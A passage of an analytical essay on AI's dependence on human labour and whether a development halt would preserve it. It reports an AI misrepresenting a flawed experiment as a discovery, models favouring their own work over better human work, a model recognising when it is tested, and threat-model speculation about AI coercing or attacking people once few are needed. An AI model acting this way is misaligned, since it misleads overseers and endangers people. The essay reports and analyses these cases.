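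The best evidence from ordinary medical practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, software estimated each woman's risk and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening in this group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, while radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial shows that a hospital can keep a person in every decision and still need far fewer people. Because a radiologist still looked at every scan, it cannot show whether the remaining reading was necessary.

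*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), an experiment at Procter & Gamble, found something similar in office work. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 of the company's professionals real product problems to solve, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37, and pairs with AI 0.39. Pairs with AI were more likely to produce the very best ideas, which may be worth a second salary in some departments. But when people had AI, adding a partner barely improved the average solution, so an employer would think of cutting the second person.

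All these experiments used AI systems much weaker than those now on sale, so a person probably adds less today to a short, well-described task. But newer systems also take on work lasting days, which gives people more to supervise. Few controlled experiments have studied work of that length.

### AI working alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid work AI can do from start to finish. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them through the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural plans, games, audio editing and data analysis. A typical project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

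The AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The evaluators judge the result as a whole, because in early trials some work satisfied every item on a checklist and still looked unprofessional. They agreed with each other 94 per cent of the time.

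In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Those six were cheap projects, so Manus would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent. Evaluators judged nearly half of all the agents' deliverables to be of poor quality and more than a third to be incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and one house looked different from one drawing to the next.

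A year later, in November 2026, the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* succeeded on 41.3 per cent of the projects, equivalent to about 99 out of 240, according to the paper's table. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 per cent. Anthropic published these figures to advertise its product, but someone else made the test, most of the test's projects are secret, and Anthropic also reported a weak score for its own previous model.

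A success rate of 41 per cent could save a client nearly 41 per cent of the human labour if checking is quick. Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average. If a client gave every project to the AI, checked each result at that speed and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, human work would fall from 28.9 hours per project to about 17.2, assuming the successes were projects of average length. This estimate is optimistic because the evaluators had a finished human version for comparison, which a client would not, and because the AI may still be succeeding mostly on the shorter projects.

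The index also leaves out much remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and those that require a team. They also excluded physical work and anything whose success takes time to judge, such as raising a website's position in search results. They think an agent that scored 100 per cent might still do worse than people at such work.

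Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version of the test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

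In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count the results as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported this as an important discovery about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, which had seen many examples of Epoch's style, still produced a chart too crowded to read.

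*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested in November met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. However, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes them poorly suited to replace the people who check their output.

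The same model can thus satisfy clients on 41 per cent of freelance projects and employers on none of Epoch's tasks. The freelance briefs contain everything the worker needs, because the researchers removed any project that did not. At Epoch, a model had to work out what mattered and what colleagues would consider good. Epoch's test is small, though, and its graders were judging possible replacements for themselves and their colleagues. The selection of tasks also makes AI look less useful than it is, since a test that drops the tasks AI has mastered can keep showing that AI fails. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and the organisation now partly automates that step.

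An average score of 82 per cent doesn't mean that people will be needed for a long time. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 82 per cent, it completes the whole task about twice in 100 attempts. At 95 per cent it succeeds about 36 times, and at 99 per cent about 82 times. Real requirements aren't independent, and the last ones may be the hardest, but an employer could still see a long run of failures followed by rapid improvement.

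The business school professor Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model is almost AGI. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He notes that this definition excludes dealing with other people, acting in the physical world, and most whole jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

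### AI at work in companies and laboratories

Anthropic probably relies on AI as heavily as any company. It stated in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of its code contributions in September and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

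The code figure is more trustworthy than the research figure, because a company can count code and faces penalties for misleading investors. The research figure depends on what "led" means, and Anthropic based it on ratings from its own models. Both figures come from a company that benefits when customers believe its product can replace labour. Even so, a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months would be hard to explain by generous grading alone.

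Neither figure measures how many engineers the company could do without. Its engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work than writing code line by line. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 45 hours to read a day's output now with the same care, so the engineers must be sampling, relying on automatic tests or letting AI do part of the reading. The company may need human checking more than ever while getting less of it per line, as Catalini and colleagues expect when checking costs more than a firm wants to pay.

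Outsiders have begun to measure AI's effect on the speed of research. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to an assessment published on 5 November by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Two days later, Linford (2026) wrote in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that evaluators estimated Anthropic's pace had doubled.

That is a large acceleration, but a small one beside a 45-fold increase in code. A simple formula shows how both could be true. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

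1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing code once took half of research time and is now 45 times faster, research as a whole is 1.96 times as fast. The other half would be work such as choosing experiments, waiting for computers to run them and deciding what the results mean. The real proportions are unknown, and producing 45 times as much code is not the same as writing it 45 times faster. But in any such process, the work that AI has not taken over soon occupies nearly all of the time, and the people who do it matter more than before until AI learns to do it too.

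How much of AI research still needs people is in dispute. Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Its staff call this list a first attempt. In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that AI could not yet automate AI research but would claim that it could.

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a similar shift in other scientific fields, concluding that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. The study, conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested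 ideas had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

This is good evidence that scientists feel busier at the laboratory bench, but weaker evidence that they save seven hours. Google sells AI, and people are poor judges of how much time it saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it. The slowdown itself is out of date because they used tools from early 2025, but the warning about relying on people's impressions still applies.

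A bottleneck protects workers only if employers need many people to do the work that AI can't. The economist Joshua Gans discusses this in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, which starts from a remark by Amodei: "If you automate 90 percent of the job, then everyone does the 10 percent". A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents, for example, has more time to understand what a client wants. But if each lawyer can now serve ten times as many clients, a law firm will keep all its lawyers only if it finds ten times as much work. Demand for divorce work presumably won't grow that much, though demand for software and scientific research might, at least for a time.

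### The people who keep the machines running

An AI system that could do every office job would still depend on physical work by people in many countries. Miners dig quartz, which other workers make into silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024, and ASML, the Dutch supplier of its most important machines, had more than 40,000. Construction crews and electricians build the data centres. Others run power stations, replace transformers, maintain telephone lines and repair undersea cables.

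The machines also break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the largest of those models on 16,384 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most were traced to hardware. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant work by staff. But moving work away from a broken chip doesn't repair it, so a data centre could run for some time without its technicians while its stock of working machines shrank.

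In a discussion in Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI going takes tens of millions of people, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agreed. Nobody has counted, and the total depends on whether one includes the people chip engineers rely on, such as farmers, doctors and those who teach new chip engineers. If the guess is about right, AI already depends directly on only around one person in a hundred worldwide.

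Cotra and Lee disagree about how long AI will need people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thought AI could plausibly become self-sufficient within five to ten years, and in *Asterisk* she put the chance at better than even within ten years. Lee put the chance below 10 per cent within twenty years. His middle estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

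Part of their disagreement is about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the robots mainly lack good enough brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. The newest evidence supports her on the speed of improvement. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo Sim, a test of controlling robots, against 27.6 per cent for its predecessor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the model helped to design three working electronic devices from scratch. But Anthropic ran the robot test itself, and in simulation, so the score does not reflect motor wear or the difficulty of building a robot hand.

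Lee also thinks robots' bodies are a serious obstacle. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals when cut. A robot that works for a week and then needs a new elbow motor may cost more than it earns. His example is Starship, whose small wheeled robots were delivering lunches at an American university six years ago. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but he still doesn't see its robots everywhere.

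The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They had run for about 1,250 hours, or roughly 31 working weeks for one person. They did a single repetitive job on a working production line, and the forearm failed more often than any other component. Factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, nearly all of them built for particular tasks. Lee expects such robots to stay cheaper than humanoids. A machine bolted to the floor does 95 or 99 per cent of the job, and a person brings it the parts and calls for help when it jams.

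The two also differ over how many robots AI would need. Cotra believes that manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year and that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Lee spoke of 100 million or a billion. If output starts at 10,000 a year and doubles annually, the total passes ten million in the tenth year and 100 million in the fourteenth, ignoring any that wear out. If it triples annually, the total passes 100 million in the tenth year. Cotra's date is therefore possible without an extraordinary advance in manufacturing, but growth would have to start now and never slow, and the robots would have to be good enough to be worth building.

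Growth could conceivably be much faster. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes a world in which AI quickly solves the control of robots, companies rush to build billions of them, and the whole machine economy copies itself every few months. Ten doublings would take just over three years at one every four months, compared with ten years at one a year. Cotra also thinks AI might skip humanoids by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. No trend exists for estimating how likely that is, so the possibility mostly adds uncertainty to her forecast.

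Lee also argues that chipmaking depends on knowledge that no manual contains. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Cotra answered that AI companies have a strong incentive to train their systems on this knowledge, because chip production is a bottleneck for them. A sufficiently capable AI could also work it out by trial and error, as the original engineers did. Both replies seem right for the chip factories, but they are less convincing for the thousands of obscure suppliers upstream, where automation would bring in less money.

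Full self-sufficiency may also be too late a point to wait for. Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots can do everything, an AI system could direct unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, although he hopes people would refuse. Such an AI would still need people for physical work, but it would not need any particular person, and a worker whom anyone could replace after a minute's instruction has little bargaining power.

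The number of people AI needs matters as much as their skill. Cotra notes that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it could manage with a few it had coerced or who had joined it willingly. Lee doubts that the number can fall so low while AI still needs people at all, because the remaining tasks are so far apart; a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody in Chile. The protection that the direct version relies on will weaken slowly if Lee is right, but could be gone years before AI can do without people if Cotra is right.

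### What would stop if people stopped

The need for people is shrinking fastest in work that comes with complete instructions and that a client can check in minutes. It is shrinking more slowly where workers have to figure out what the job is, and there is little sign yet that it has shrunk much in mining, construction and repair. The need for people to check AI's work is growing, though firms can leave the work unchecked. Office workers could therefore lose most of their leverage over employers and governments, which is the concern of the institutional version, while AI still depends completely on electricians.

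These tests all measure what AI can do, but people's leverage depends on what happens when they withdraw their work. A company may be unable to automate a job and still manage for months without anyone doing it. It may also keep employing people whom AI could already replace, because customers like them, the law requires a person's signature or the department has not yet been reorganised. The tests also don't measure what governments get from citizens besides labour, such as taxes, military service and consent.

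Strikes come closer to measuring this. In July 2024 several thousand members of the largest union at Samsung Electronics walked out, many of them from its chip plants. They hoped to disrupt production, but Samsung said the strike had not done so. Its factories are highly automated, and enough staff stayed at work to keep them running. Samsung had a reason to play down the effect, and a short strike by some workers cannot show what would happen if all of them stayed away until the machines began to fail. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain of AI production, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and track that number from year to year.

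## Whether a halt would keep people needed

AI still depends on people for physical work, for deciding what is worth doing and for checking the results. Premise 4 of the halt argument is that stopping AI at the right point would preserve this dependence. The premise could be false even if every government agreed to a halt. AI might keep improving under whatever limit governments set, and even if it stopped improving, firms could still replace people with the AI they already had.

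### Limits on training computation

Computation is the easiest thing for governments to limit, because inspectors can count chips. The trouble is that developers keep learning to get the same performance from less of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that a model's score C depends on its training computation F:

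C = k log F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the training method. Ho and colleagues estimated k at about 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models in each family with the same method but at different sizes. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six.

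Three years of improvement at that rate would be equivalent to using about 200 times as much computation. The estimated rate is very uncertain because the three families gave different values of k, and it ranges from almost no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. Leading models were gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues calculate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units. On these figures, a cap on training computation would have prevented a little less than half of the progress.

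A cap might do somewhat better than that, because some methods work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Developers kept below a cap would never benefit from techniques that help only above it. Nobody knows how many such techniques remain to be found.

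More recent evidence suggests that a cap would have to be very low to have much effect. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in one training run. His disclosure covers only most of the models, so the very strongest may have used more. Even so, the cap in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is 10^27, so it would have allowed most of the 2026 Claude models, which used less than a tenth of that amount.

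Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of improvement.

Governments could limit a company's total computation instead of the size of its training runs. If they limited only training runs, a company could use its spare chips to look for better methods. Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments. Limiting the total would therefore slow the search for better methods.

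### Perplexity as the limit

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how poorly a model predicts the next word in a text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from a single process, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data. A minimum perplexity would restrict better pretraining methods as well as larger training runs, which is an advantage over a cap on computation. Developers can also measure perplexity before they train the model to do particular jobs. Constantin reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

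Pachocki published the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Progress on general measures of capability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree on why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

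Kaplan mainly objects that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

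A halt that only limits perplexity could easily fail to keep people useful, because models learn to write code and solve scientific problems during reinforcement learning. A developer could keep training a model to replace programmers without lowering its perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If governments had frozen perplexity at about GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of the progress that followed.

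In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would escape a perplexity limit. He studied 19 reasoning models with open weights, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A perplexity limit would therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that this may not hold for the leading closed models. The estimate may also overstate the limit's effect, because developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

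Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Kaplan adds that customers do not pay for low perplexity, so a developer loses almost nothing by raising it. To score badly on a test of the finished product, though, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

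Kaplan also fears that a limit would push developers towards small models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, which might behave worse. In Anthropic's automated tests, its small model Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, compared with 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that small models behave worse, because Fable 5.2 was the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

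Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit as one part of a slowdown, if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Kaplan would rather track the general capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Limiting the capability of finished models comes closest to what premise 4 requires, but none of these measures counts the people whose work AI still needs.

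### Wages after AI stops improving

Suppose a halt works and no AI system ever becomes more capable than those now on sale. The wage ceiling for work that AI can also do is still c × h/a, where c is the value of an hour of AI time and h/a is the ratio of the person's output to the AI's. Even if a halt stops AI from getting better at the job, AI time can still get cheaper. If c falls by 30 per cent a year, a wage ceiling of $200 an hour drops to $5.65 in ten years.

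The 30 per cent is only an illustration, and the real rate depends on what can still improve during the halt. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who wrote that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, a fall in cost of 24 per cent a year. That fall could continue if governments froze all AI software but not chip design. Most proposed halts would also let developers make cheaper models of the same capability, so costs might fall much faster. *From AGI to ASI* assumed a fourfold fall each year, and Epoch AI's estimate of 47 per cent a quarter is equivalent to 92 per cent a year.

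| What keeps improving | Yearly fall in the cost of AI time | Ceiling after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 24% | $152 | $87 | $12.50 |
| Chips and software, slower estimate | 75% | $50 | $3.13 | Under 1 cent |
| Chips and software, faster estimate | 92% | $16 | 10 cents | Under 1 cent |

The bottom two rows are doubtful beyond the first few years, since developers probably make the easiest savings first. The calculation also uses the cost of AI time as a measure of its value, but while chips are scarce, an hour of AI time can be worth far more than it costs to supply, as Smith argued.

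According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A halt could even increase the supply of AI workers at first, because companies that stopped training new models could use the freed chips to run more copies of existing ones.

None of this applies to tasks that AI cannot do at all, because a is zero there and the wage has no such ceiling. This work may become more valuable as what AI makes becomes plentiful, which is why wages eventually recover in Korinek and Suh's scenario where automation stops partway. Whether premise 4 is true therefore depends mostly on how much of this work is left and how many people can do it. A translator who loses her job to a frozen AI model cannot become an electrician within a month, and if thousands of translators do retrain, electricians' pay will fall.

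Robots could reduce the work left for people even during a halt. PauseAI does not want to restrict narrow systems such as the image classifiers in self-driving cars. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but lorry drivers could still lose their jobs during the pause. Engineers could also build cheaper and more durable robot bodies for existing models to control. If the aim is to keep people useful to AI, leaving robotics unrestricted matters more than any improvement in chatbots, because physical work is the main thing AI systems still need from people.

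Firms are also far from using everything that current AI can do. Suppose today's models could do 40 per cent of a country's office work, but firms have handed over only 5 per cent. If firms close a fifth of the remaining gap each year, AI will be doing about 29 per cent after five years and 36 per cent after ten, even with no new models. A halt might speed this up, because managers would no longer have a better model to wait for.

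### Choosing where to stop

In the direct version, the halt must come before AI can keep its machines running without people. It may have to come earlier, before AI needs so few people that it would gain by attacking the rest. In the institutional version, the halt must come before firms and governments can manage without most of their workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That point will probably come first, since AI is replacing office work faster than repair work.

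For some work, the point at which a halt would keep people needed has already passed. AI can complete many well-specified freelance projects by itself, and a hospital using AI can screen for breast cancer with far fewer readings by radiologists. PauseAI's proposed stopping point, roughly the level of GPT-4, quickly became obsolete.

Governments would have to withdraw existing models to restore the need for people in such work, but they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed model in cyber capabilities. If the gap is similar for other skills, it is already too late for a government to undo a year of progress.

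Someone would also have to notice the right moment to halt. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their capability score could reveal a sudden acceleration. The score usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it gave a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. A government could use such a signal to start an investigation, but stopping an industry on that basis alone would be rash.

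The public also learns about the most capable models late. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model in August with nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. By November it had a stronger internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could see these models in time, but they would still measure what AI can do, while the halt depends on how much anyone would miss the people who do the same work now. Wages are no better as a warning, because in Korinek and Suh's model they rise until shortly before they collapse.

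Political delay would matter more than slow detection. If leading models keep gaining 0.55 units a year, and it takes three months to detect a dangerous trend and two years to negotiate a treaty, the models would advance by more than twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. PauseAI cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice that people facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it were the earliest possible. That advice is sensible when a late halt is useless and an early one is merely expensive, but it would have supported a halt at almost any time in the past decade.

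### Rival states and secret projects

Amodei rejects a pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. To prevent this, PauseAI proposes an international treaty, backed by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. The group thinks this could work because the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply of advanced chips, and because large data centres are hard to hide. It expects that criminals and other private groups could not train AGI in secret until at least a decade after the big companies could.

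Kaplan's disclosure makes that decade look optimistic. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips can do 10^26 operations in about 290 days. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on more chips than that. If efficiency improved sixfold a year for two more years, the same 10,000 chips could train an equivalent model in about eight days.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. One reply pointed out that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 operations, and that the amount of computation the dangerous capabilities require is what matters. Another concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Both replies seem right. Inspectors would also have to look well beyond the leading developers, which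 Epoch AI estimates together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

A halt is also less likely to keep people useful if only some countries join. Suppose Britain stops its companies from using more capable AI to answer telephones. A bank could move its call centre to a country without the rule, and the British staff would still lose their jobs. The government could ban the imported service, but it would then have to police services delivered over the internet. Nurses and plumbers would be easier to protect because they work in person.

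### A sudden jump when the halt ends

Chips and training methods could improve during a halt without anyone using them to build stronger models. When the halt ended, developers could apply all the improvements at once. Researchers call this an overhang. Belrose's figures imply that after ten years of better chips, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power. Better training methods could matter even more. If research continued at the pace Ho and colleagues estimate and chips also improved, then after three years a developer could train the equivalent of a model several hundred times larger for the same money.

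By their formula, capability would then jump by about one unit, or nearly twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Leading models would have gained about 1.65 units over those three years without a halt, so AI would still be less capable, but workers would face most of the change in months instead of years. A sudden shift in power could also start the kind of conflict that Goldstein describes, because people might not trust any agreement to survive the shift.

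Governments could reduce the jump in AI progress after a halt by lifting the limit gradually. PauseAI also wants to pause relevant improvements in chips and algorithms, although it admits that software is harder to trace than hardware. Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that an overhang makes a halt harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good. For workers, the balance depends on how governments used the delay.

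### Benefits forgone

Amodei also objects that a halt would give up great benefits, especially in medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, 600,000 more people would die for each year of delay. Supporters of a halt can reply that doctors and scientists would still have today's AI, which they have barely begun to use, and that a catastrophe would kill far more people. The second reply is weaker in the institutional version, where people may lose influence without dying.

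The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worried that concern about AI could eventually go too far. PauseAI summarises the danger as a pause that becomes a taboo, so that humanity never gets the benefits of AI, including its possible help in preventing other threats. The group answers that governments should state in advance when development may resume. It proposes waiting until developers can build provably safe AI, but a halt meant to keep people useful would need a different condition.

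### If institutions set the pace

A different objection is that a halt aims at the wrong thing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on people and organisations than on AI's capability. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they treat alignment as only one of many defences. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, describes their example from medicine, in which AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to redesign the trials.

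If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a halt is less urgent, because organisations that are slow to adopt AI will go on needing people for years after it could replace them. A halt would also be less effective, because most of the disruption in the next decade would come from organisations learning to use AI that already exists. It would forgo fewer benefits too, since hospitals and laboratories could not have put much more capable AI to use straight away.

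Their argument is about speed, however, and even slow change can leave people unneeded. The horse population took forty years to collapse, but it did collapse. Change may also be quick, because a new company that runs on AI from the start has no departments to reorganise. If it undercuts its older competitors, they will have to change quickly or close. Established organisations can also move fast when they want to. Anthropic's engineers handed most of their code writing to Claude within about two years, although software is easier to test than most work, so other industries may take much longer.

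### A temporary or a permanent halt

A temporary halt would have to keep people needed only until something else could protect them. Governments could use the time to give everyone an ownership share in AI or a legal right to an income, while researchers worked on alignment. People could negotiate while they were still able to strike, vote and refuse to cooperate. If only chips were improving, a $200 wage ceiling would take five years to fall to $50, which might be long enough. If software also kept getting cheaper, workers whose jobs AI can already do might lose their bargaining power within a year or two.

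The time gained by a halt might go unused, because a halt removes some of the pressure to act, and the companies and governments that benefit from AI would have little reason to give up their advantage early. It would also be hard to know when to end the halt. Researchers can test a model's behaviour before they release it, but there is no way to test whether a right to an income would survive once the people who hold it are no longer needed. Aguirre would leave the decision to build more powerful systems to humanity as a whole, once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely. That principle is reasonable, but governments would still need a way to judge which institutions are strong enough.

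A permanent halt would need no such decision, because it would rely on people remaining useful. But it would have to cover much more than the most advanced models. Governments would have to stop AI time from getting cheaper, limit the number of copies and prevent robots from taking over physical work, and they would have to enforce these rules in every country for ever. If the agreement had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting five years but only a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty. Each generation would also have to give up the same cures and keep doing the same dangerous jobs so that the next one would still be needed.
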